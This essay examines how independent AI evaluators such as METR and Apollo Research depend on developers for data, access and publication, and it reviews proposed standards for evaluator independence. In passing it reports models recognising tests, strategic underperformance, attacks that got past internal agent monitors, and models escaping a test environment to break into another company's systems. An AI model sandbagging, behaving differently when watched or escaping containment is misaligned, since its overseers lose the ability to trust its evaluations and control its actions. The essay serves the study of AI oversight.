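The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a danger threshold, while models close to one might also benefit from robustness assessments. This saves effort, but the developer usually judges the distance to the threshold from its own tests. If those tests missed a dangerous ability, the developer might ask only for a check of its existing work, even though a separate test would be more likely to find the problem.

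### Separate tests of the same model

METR and Apollo Research provided two separate sources of evidence on whether GPT-5 could tell that it was being tested. METR had seen signs of this in the model's reasoning on METR's own tasks. Apollo found the same thing in more than 4,600 samples across 26 evaluations designed to draw out deception. Apollo also found less of this awareness in runs where the model acted covertly, which suggests the model may behave better when it suspects a test.

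METR and Apollo both depended on OpenAI for access to the model's reasoning, and OpenAI published both findings in its system card. But this shared dependence cannot easily explain why the findings agreed. If OpenAI's training had taught the model to hide its thoughts about tests, both organisations would have underestimated, not overestimated, the model's awareness of being tested.

A summary can obscure real agreement of this kind. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* attributes the general finding that some models recognise tests to "laboratory studies and developer evaluations". Readers cannot tell from this wording how many organisations found it, or whether any of the "developer evaluations" were outsiders' tests that a developer had published.

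Separate tests can be even more informative when they disagree. OpenAI and the security firm Irregular both tested Codex-Max's hacking ability. In OpenAI's simulated networks, Codex-Max succeeded in all four scenarios that GPT-5 had failed. Irregular found Codex-Max about as good as GPT-5 or slightly worse.

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5 solved | Codex-Max solved |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
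| Medium | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Hard | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The blog post *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* pointed out this conflict between OpenAI's and Irregular's results. Chance could explain a gap of three challenges out of 41, but not why Irregular missed the large improvement that OpenAI saw. Compaction is a likelier explanation, because OpenAI used it fully, while Irregular had too little time to experiment with it extensively.

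OpenAI and Irregular nevertheless agreed that the model could not automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Irregular's agreement is some evidence for this conclusion because it used its own challenges and reported a result that did not match OpenAI's account of a more capable model. It would be stronger evidence if Irregular had tested the model at full strength. OpenAI's safety framework also defined what counts as a dangerous hacker, and Irregular's conclusion closely follows that definition's wording. The shared definition makes the two verdicts comparable, but if OpenAI had set the threshold too high, both would be too reassuring.

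Apollo Research's tests of Codex-Max also complicate METR's reassuring finding of no evidence that the model was deliberately underperforming. In some of its own tasks, Apollo found that the model strategically underperformed more often than GPT-5. This bears directly on whether METR's measurements can be trusted, but a reader who followed only the summaries of METR's report would not have learned of it. Apollo designs scenarios to provoke such behaviour, so its result does not show that the model held back on METR's tests. Apollo also still thought the model was probably incapable of causing a catastrophe by scheming.

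## What evaluators with inside access added in 2026

An evaluator that reviews a developer's risk report starts from the developer's document and often runs no new tests, so it could easily repeat what the developer said. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and repeatedly agreed that the risk was low, but it became more critical of the reasons Anthropic gave. A METR team also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reached a conclusion about how fast the company's research was moving that went beyond what Anthropic had told the public.

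### The 2025 pilot

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for ones its safety policy might later require, and published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

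Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning while working on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic applied these three claims to nine ways a model might prepare a catastrophe, such as poisoning a later model's training data or planting hidden weaknesses in code.

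METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts Anthropic's conclusion but disputes part of the argument. Anthropic expected that a model plotting something complicated would reveal the plot in its written reasoning. METR replied that a model might pursue a bad goal by something like instinct, without writing it down, and that Anthropic's tests might not detect the goal. METR still thought this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

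METR already had its own time horizon estimates for the Claude models. Most of its other evidence came from Anthropic, some of it in answer to METR's questions. For example, METR asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR accepted many of the answers on good faith, and acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer determined to game the review.

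The two organisations had disagreed more than their final documents suggest. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor problems, after Anthropic had revised its report to address many of METR's objections. Such revisions are a contribution by the evaluator, but they also make the two documents agree more. Someone who compares only the final versions cannot tell which of its original claims Anthropic dropped or changed in response to METR.

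### A conclusion METR accepted and an argument it rejected

METR made its disagreements easier to see in 2026. For Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published one review of the original text and another of a revision that Anthropic had not yet released. It did the same for a section about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and asked readers to rely on its review of the original.

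In that section Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and that its own earlier research had shown how badly people answer such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's broadest objection was that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, which could also be dangerous.

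METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

This changes how a reader should weigh the two verdicts. In the earlier example, a developer's "safe" verdict raised the reader's confidence from 50% to 75%, and an equally accurate independent evaluator raised it to 90%. If the evaluator also shows that the developer had no evidence for its verdict, the reader should return to 50% before adding the evaluator's evidence. That brings confidence back to 75%, as if only the evaluator had called the model safe. METR did not go quite that far, because it thought the survey provided little evidence rather than none.

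### Agreement that the risk was low, for other reasons

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent much of the potential harm. The section also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is not an independent judge of its own alignment.

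In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

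Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, so their agreement with Anthropic is weak evidence. Their criticisms deserve more weight, since an evaluator that echoed the developer would not have made them. Their reason for agreeing may also soon stop applying, because Anthropic's models keep getting more capable.

METR reviewed the same report's section on automated research in November (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that accelerates research.

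| Date of METR's review | Subject | METR's view of the risk | METR's main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Low | The models might reason about bad goals without writing them down |
| May 2026 | Research automated by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Very low | Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | Low, as a best guess | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
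| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | Low | The July models might already have crossed the warning threshold |

A reader who saw only the third column would think that METR had approved Anthropic's work four times.

### Attacks on the monitoring systems

An evaluator can also test a company's monitoring by trying to get past it. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that one of its staff members had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee also found new weaknesses.

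These results depend much less on the developer's word than a review of a risk report does. If an attack gets past a monitor, the monitor has a weakness, whatever the company believed about it. A failure to find any weakness would have been less informative, because one or two people working for three weeks can easily miss something. The repairs are harder to confirm from outside. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not verified this.

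### How METR measured acceleration at Anthropic

METR's longest investigation looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

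According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR received more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it analysed Anthropic's measurements of them and made none of its own.

Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI devised to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. METR calculated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

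The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices, such as a different assumption about how benchmark task difficulty varies, gave estimates from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

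Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals and gradable results. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and it was unsure how far the finding applied to more open-ended work.

Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate. METR also had information about newer, unreleased models, and including them made a lasting change in that rate look more likely. METR knew when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the others.

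METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was much less sure of this estimate, and Anthropic's staff were divided on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the main reason for the acceleration.

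### How much of the evidence was Anthropic's

METR chose the methods and drew the conclusions, but Anthropic or its employees supplied nearly all of the evidence it described.

| Evidence | Who supplied it | How METR used it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | Anthropic | To estimate that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before |
| Data on training computing power | Anthropic | To rule out faster growth in computing power as the cause |
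| About 15 interviews | Anthropic's employees, answering METR's questions | To help judge how AI was changing their work |
| Informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service | Anthropic's employees, who on average said AI made them about 12 times faster | As very loose evidence |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress, other internal measures and forecasts | Anthropic | To reach its conclusions, although Anthropic redacted the details |

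Without the analysis, anyone repeating the staff's answers to the Slack poll would have reported a speed-up six times as large as METR's estimate. A person who works twelve times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish, and may test ten ideas without finding one that works.

But METR's analysis could not correct false data. Outsiders can test Anthropic's released models and might notice if the company had misreported their scores, but they could not test the unreleased models, which were the ones that made lasting acceleration look more likely.

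Mowshowitz cites two other estimates of acceleration from system cards published by Anthropic, at least 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from one for a Haiku model. These figures and METR's 1.9 all depended on what Anthropic knew about its own models, so they are not three separate findings. METR's figure is better understood as an outsider's analysis of more of the company's data.

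Mowshowitz changed his expectations only slightly after reading METR's report, because he had already taken into account company insiders' warnings that AI was accelerating their research. He thought readers should have known that these warnings were reactions to private information. Someone who had dismissed the warnings as marketing had more reason to change their mind, because METR had examined the data behind them. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either, so it is unlikely that they simply found what they expected.

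Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributed the finding to "an independent monitoring group". The phrase fairly describes METR, but METR's data did not come from an independent source.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. It let METR freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

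METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks as evidence METR had seen but could not describe. Some redactions were hard to explain without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

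The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can see from METR's published analysis of the benchmark scores that the answer could lie anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, but they cannot see much of the other evidence that persuaded most of the team to settle on about 2. They have even less evidence for the finding, which Lorica reports, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. To judge that finding, they would need to know where METR looked for bottlenecks, and Anthropic redacted that analysis.

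According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. This is another reason for caution. A trustworthy summary can replace most of the evidence when there is only one way to read it, but when experts could reasonably read it in different ways, readers of the summary mainly learn what one group of experts thought.

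Anthropic also limited the investigation midway through by cancelling METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the cancellation does not show that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, but any claim Anthropic makes about this division still depends on the company's word.

Anthropic had redacted nothing in the October review, even though it had the right to redact any part of it or veto its publication. The October reviewers had worked only from a risk report, whereas the acceleration team had spent weeks with research data that competitors would want, so the difference does not mean that Anthropic had become more secretive. As evaluators gain deeper access, more of the evidence that persuades them is likely to be confidential, so they may publish a smaller share of it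 even under better terms.

### The public and private versions of the August report

METR's access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic believed and what it had told the public. In August Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this and the company's statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its products.

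The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed a factor of 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

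The public statement was consistent with an estimate of 1.97, but most readers would probably have imagined a lower number. They also could not have known that Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2. Claims about Iraq's weapons also lost their caveats between the analysts and the public, but in that case nobody outside the government could compare the versions until after the war.

Anthropic could have redacted the private figures from METR's review but evidently let METR publish the comparison. This is better evidence of METR's freedom to criticise than a contract clause would be, because the finding embarrassed Anthropic and METR needed the company's confidential information to reach it.

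METR's finding that progress was twice as fast does not directly contradict Anthropic's claim that AI had not doubled its research speed. Anthropic compared its work with what it could have done without AI, whereas METR compared the present with an earlier period, when staff already had some help from AI. METR also thought that AI had caused only part of the change. If AI was responsible for 80% of a rise from 1 to 2, then AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. These figures are too uncertain to show whether AI had doubled Anthropic's research speed.

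On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic said it had based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It therefore did not concede that its July models had already crossed the threshold, although METR considered it plausible that they had. METR's work may have hastened the announcement, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

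### The pledges and agreements of autumn 2026

METR's acceleration team was already working when AI companies began making public promises about outside evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment of its models and safety practices. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge leaves the most important questions, such as what the evaluator may see and publish, to each company's agreements.

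On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members, and that Anthropic gave them equipment and a workspace but could require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, wrote that the arrangement raised questions about independent oversight and transparency. Anthropic was also in early discussions with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

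The reviewers who criticised Anthropic's report on 20 October did not have this new access. Anthropic had engaged them before the announcement, and they expected later work to have different terms. Their review therefore shows that METR could criticise Anthropic under the old arrangement, but it does not test the new one.

OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors followed in November. Mowshowitz complained that the agreements gave less access than the chief executive had pledged, but their limits on publication may prove just as important. If METR had been under a rule like the one that stops Transluce from publishing results about OpenAI's internal models, it could not have used the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models in its public estimate. Readers would have had only the public models to go on, and could have concluded from them that progress had jumped only once.

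### Conclusions without public evidence

Anthropic says it uses these arrangements because it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. The aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does.

METR's work in 2026 partly supports this. Nobody working from public documents could have discovered how the two versions of the August report differed, or that the examples Anthropic left out made its monitoring look weaker. Publishing everything might also have increased the risk, if the redacted research methods would really have helped competitors accelerate. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, made this argument after METR's report came out. Brinsa reports that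 he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

But in November the public received METR's conclusions and only a minority of the evidence METR had found most informative, which is less than Anthropic promises in its argument. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions. The missing evidence matters most to readers who suspect that METR is too close to Anthropic, for instance because a member of the team had received and declined a job offer from the company. They cannot settle the doubt themselves, because most of that evidence is not public. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, but readers have to trust that review as well.

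Knowing that an evaluator had a desk and a laptop inside the company helps readers judge what it could have noticed, but it isn't evidence about the model. For that, readers need to know what the evaluator found and how. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement with METR that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second team could repeat an attack on a monitoring system, but it would need the same confidential data from Anthropic to repeat METR's assessment of the company's acceleration. A second reading of that data would be valuable because METR found so much of it ambiguous.

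Published evidence also lets other people draw conclusions that neither the developer nor the evaluator has drawn. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work. After reading their report alongside Anthropic's safety policy, she wrote that the company's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed. METR had called this only plausible, and only for the July models, and Anthropic had not yet announced anything. Because both documents were public, people outside the two organisations could dispute her reading, but they cannot dispute METR's reading of the redacted evidence in the same way.

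Evaluators' conclusions also come after a delay. METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it covered. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it would have made as much progress in those sixteen weeks as in about 32 weeks at the old rate. Brinsa argues that this delay matters more as AI models help build their successors, because a company may be using the next model before outsiders finish judging the last one.

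Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but he accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He thought METR was implying that its hidden evidence made a stronger case than the public evidence. He therefore endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then see METR's full report, along with other evidence that METR never requested or that Anthropic declined to provide.

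## Rules and tests for an evaluator's independence

A congressional subpoena might reveal the evidence behind one of METR's reports. General rules could do more, but each proposal so far reduces only some of the ways an evaluator can depend on a developer, and most involve trade-offs in secrecy, money or time. The least demanding proposal discloses the dependence to readers without removing it.

### Source statements

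Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires US intelligence analysts to give a numbered reference whenever a judgment depends on a source. The reference should lead to the most original source that has the information in usable form. Analysts also describe whatever affects a source's quality, such as its access, motives and possible bias. The current version of the directive dates from January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and replaced one from 2007.

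The directive also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which assesses all of a report's sources together. It should cover the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence, which sources matter most to the main judgments, and which ones meaningfully support or contradict each other. Such a statement in the 2002 Estimate on Iraq would have shown that the claim about mobile laboratories came almost entirely from Curveball. After the CIA judged him a fabricator, numbered references would have helped the agencies find the conclusions they needed to revisit.

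An AI evaluation could carry a similar statement of about half a page. For METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it might contain the following.

| Item | What readers would learn |
|---|---|
| Data | METR ran its own tests on 170 tasks, and OpenAI supplied some benchmark scores |
| Model version | METR tested an early checkpoint and a later one that OpenAI declared final, which a bug may have affected |
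| Assurances | METR assumed that several of OpenAI's statements were true, including that nobody had suppressed the model's relevant abilities |
| Funding | METR took no fee, but OpenAI has given it access and free tokens |
| Redactions and approval | OpenAI had to approve the report, and METR did not change its conclusions as a result |
| Supporting and conflicting sources | OpenAI's expectations matched the verdict, but METR had used them as evidence; Apollo Research found that the model sometimes underperformed deliberately |

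A reader could see from the last row that OpenAI's expectations and METR's verdict come partly from the same source, whereas Apollo's finding came from separate tests.

METR had already disclosed most of these facts in a long report, but OpenAI's summary left out several of them. The statement would therefore help most if developers had to reprint it wherever they described the evaluation. METR has since come closer to this format by placing a redaction summary at the top of its assessment of Anthropic. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for developers' own documents, starting with chemical and biological dangers. It covers what each evaluation tests, how the testers ran it and how the results affected decisions.

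Directive 206 does much less for the public than for officials, because agencies must remove the sourcing information before they release a product publicly. AI evaluations need to keep that information in their public versions, since the public is one of their main audiences. But developers will want to keep secret some of the facts that reveal a common source. A source statement also cannot make two sources independent. Readers would learn that METR had relied on OpenAI for a fact, but not whether the fact was true.

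### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations, with a checklist for evaluators to complete. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and RAND among the other founding members, and notes that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. Many of the evaluators whose work the standard will be used to judge therefore helped write it.

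*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises the conditions on access and autonomy. SecureBio has published an account of how it follows the standard.

| Part of AEF-1 | Requirement | Dependence it reduces | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | At least open-ended queries, and ideally access to the model's internals, with enough time and computing power | Data | It requests versions without safety filters and tells readers if its access was insufficient |
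| Control (section 2.2) | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Interest | It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs but never accepts funding that depends on the results |
| Conflicts (section 2.4) | The evaluator discloses relevant conflicts, such as shares held by a competitor | Interest | It discloses its funding, or the lack of it, in every public report |
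| Analytic autonomy | The evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of results | Method and publication | It shows developers its report in advance so that they can identify confidential business information |

SecureBio does not let developers redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. When it withholds material, it tells readers whether the omission affects its conclusions. These rules protect findings better than giving the developer a right of approval would, although the developer may still remove some of the evidence.

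SecureBio also takes precautions that go beyond the standard. It keeps one set of questions that it never shares and compares each model's score on that set with its score on the others. A model that does much better on the shared questions may have seen them during training. SecureBio gives developers only overall scores, which makes it harder to train a model for particular questions. Where publication is appropriate, it releases its own report alongside the developer's so that readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary.

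AEF-1 assesses individual evaluations, so it applies only once an evaluator has enough access to conduct one. Adan and colleagues ask who controls that access and whether it will last. In their study of twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, some teams designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding or model access they needed. These teams had at most partial independence. The researchers count free credits from a provider as only partial control because the provider can withdraw them. Developers can likewise withdraw METR's access to unreleased models, however well its evaluations score on the AEF-1 checklist.

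### Bak-Coleman's objections

After Bak-Coleman published his first criticism of the Forum's ties to industry, people involved in the project referred him to AEF-1. In his second post, on 3 December 2026, he argues that the 19-page document is full of loopholes and ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest.

His first objection is to the word "simultaneously" in the checklist's question about whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor. That wording allowed METR to answer "No" in its assessment of Anthropic, despite one evaluator's job talks. It also excludes recent jobs and consulting contracts, which a look-back period like PNAS's 48 months would cover.

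Section 2.4 of AEF-1 does also have a general clause requiring evaluators to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A pending job offer plausibly counts, and METR did disclose the talks. But a specific question matters most for people who overlook or play down a conflict. The Forum could easily add a look-back period and a line about job offers.

Bak-Coleman also points out that section 2.2 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. Under that clause, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, although section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose any shares that OpenAI held. Disclosure may be enough for a small stake, because readers can discount the evaluator's criticism, but not for control, which would let a competitor decide which tests the evaluator ran and which results it published.

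Under American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology rules, someone with ties to a company whose product competes with one under review may join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule. A former OpenAI employee could then explain how the company trains its models without helping to decide the verdict. The evaluator would keep much of the scarce expertise that people cite as a reason for tolerating conflicts of interest.

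Other gaps involve family and donors. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister and whose organisation takes money from a charity run by their father, an investor in the company. No specific question on the checklist would cover either tie, though a longer checklist could.

An evaluator that hopes to test the developer's next model has a reason to please the developer, even if it discloses that hope. To remove that reason, the developer could guarantee access to several future models in advance, or an outside body could choose the evaluator, as the researchers in Gujarat did when they assigned auditors at random. The Forum does not appear to have replied publicly to the second post.

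### The open letter

On 18 September 2026, after several chief executives had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter setting five minimum conditions for such work. More than 200 people have since signed it in a personal capacity, according to Transluce.

1. Developers should use evaluators that they do not own or govern and with which they have no other significant business. The evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and reduce their conflicts, and accept no reward that depends on what they find.
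2. Developers should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Developers may redact material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety.
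4. Developers should not retaliate over unflattering findings. Evaluators need reasonable protection against lawsuits and confidence that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators should have the access that the company's own senior risk assessors have, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, and should be able to speak to staff one to one.

The second condition could expose errors that a single evaluator would miss, though less often if the organisations share donors and methods. The fourth addresses an evaluator's fear of losing money after a harsh report, but the evaluator could keep its funding and still not be invited to examine the next model.

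Evaluators do not yet seem able to insist on these minimums. Two months after the letter, Transluce, which chairs the Forum, accepted an agreement that bars it from publishing any results about OpenAI's internal models. That ban appears broader than the redactions the third condition allows. The signatories describe embedded evaluation as a complement to greater public transparency and wider access for independent researchers.

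### Working inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) turns these general conditions into a more detailed procedure. It proposes that evaluators examine how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models remain aligned throughout their development. The company would give evaluators any information they requested unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with them. The evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months.

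The developer would have a narrow right to redact and would have to publish its response to the evaluators' recommendations. Serious problems would go to the board or another oversight body and, if they remained unresolved, to the government. Evaluators would depend less on the developer's assurances because they could examine records and test systems themselves. The developer would also have less control over timing because the evaluators would already be there when something went wrong.

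An evaluator can work at the developer's offices and still lack essential evidence. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

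Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. For example, if a developer claimed that its monitors catch most attempts at sabotage, the evaluator would attempt some sabotage. Such a test can show that the claim is false, whereas a general tour of the developer's safety work might produce only a favourable impression. But if the developer chose the claims, it could leave out the dangers it had handled worst, so evaluators also need the right to add claims.

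Embedded work adds to the security risks of outside access, because evaluators inside a developer's office may see secrets unrelated to their task. A report by the British defence think tank RUSI (2026) maps different kinds of access against these risks. Google supported the report and has an interest in how much access outsiders get, so its support belongs in any source statement about the report.

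Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off-site and requiring a cooling-off period before they move elsewhere. Supervision and cooling-off periods would have the same drawbacks as the similar measures companies and evaluators discussed in autumn 2026.

### Levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how much of an evaluator's conclusion still depends on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit of the whole company can justify. They differ from the access levels described earlier, which concern what an evaluator can do with a model.

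| Level | What auditors can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on the company's information and mainly judge particular systems; this is the best of current practice | A starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | They see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
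| AAL-3 | They take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | They can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The less a reader trusts the developer, the more they gain from a higher level. The neutral evaluator in the earlier examples passes 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. Suppose that for one unsafe model in five, the developer's assurances are false in a way that makes the test useless, and the evaluator passes 90% of those models too. It then passes 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 42% of unsafe models. A pass raises the reader's confidence that the model is safe from 75% to 87%, compared with 90% if the evaluator could verify the assurances. If the assurances were false in this way for half of the unsafe models, a pass would raise confidence only to 82%.

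Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they remain valid. A finding would lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer held, for example after a company changed the model. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and auditors would face cooling-off periods when moving to or from industry.

This would need many more qualified auditors than now exist. Brundage and colleagues want the field to grow quickly without lowering its standards, but those aims conflict when most experts already work for developers or for a handful of evaluators. Brundage's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know auditing well, but their organisations could gain from more demand for it.

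### Licences and pooled money

If developers choose and pay their auditors, pressure from clients may weaken even a strict standard. Kalkar and colleagues examine a scheme of "independent verification organisations", licensed expert bodies that judge whether an AI system meets set criteria. An oversight body would license these organisations and check that they still deserved their licences. The scheme would also separate the companies that pay from the organisations that evaluate them.

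A verification would apply only to a particular version of a model, used for a stated purpose under stated conditions, and not to a model family or a company's brand. This would prevent a developer from citing a favourable finding about one checkpoint as evidence about the next, but evaluators would have to reassess the model after each substantial change.

Several groups have proposed ways to break the link between paying an evaluator and selecting one. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* favours a pooled industry fund and uses Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as its model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* would have one institution handle both accreditation and funding. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, similar to the board that oversees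 the accountants of American public companies.

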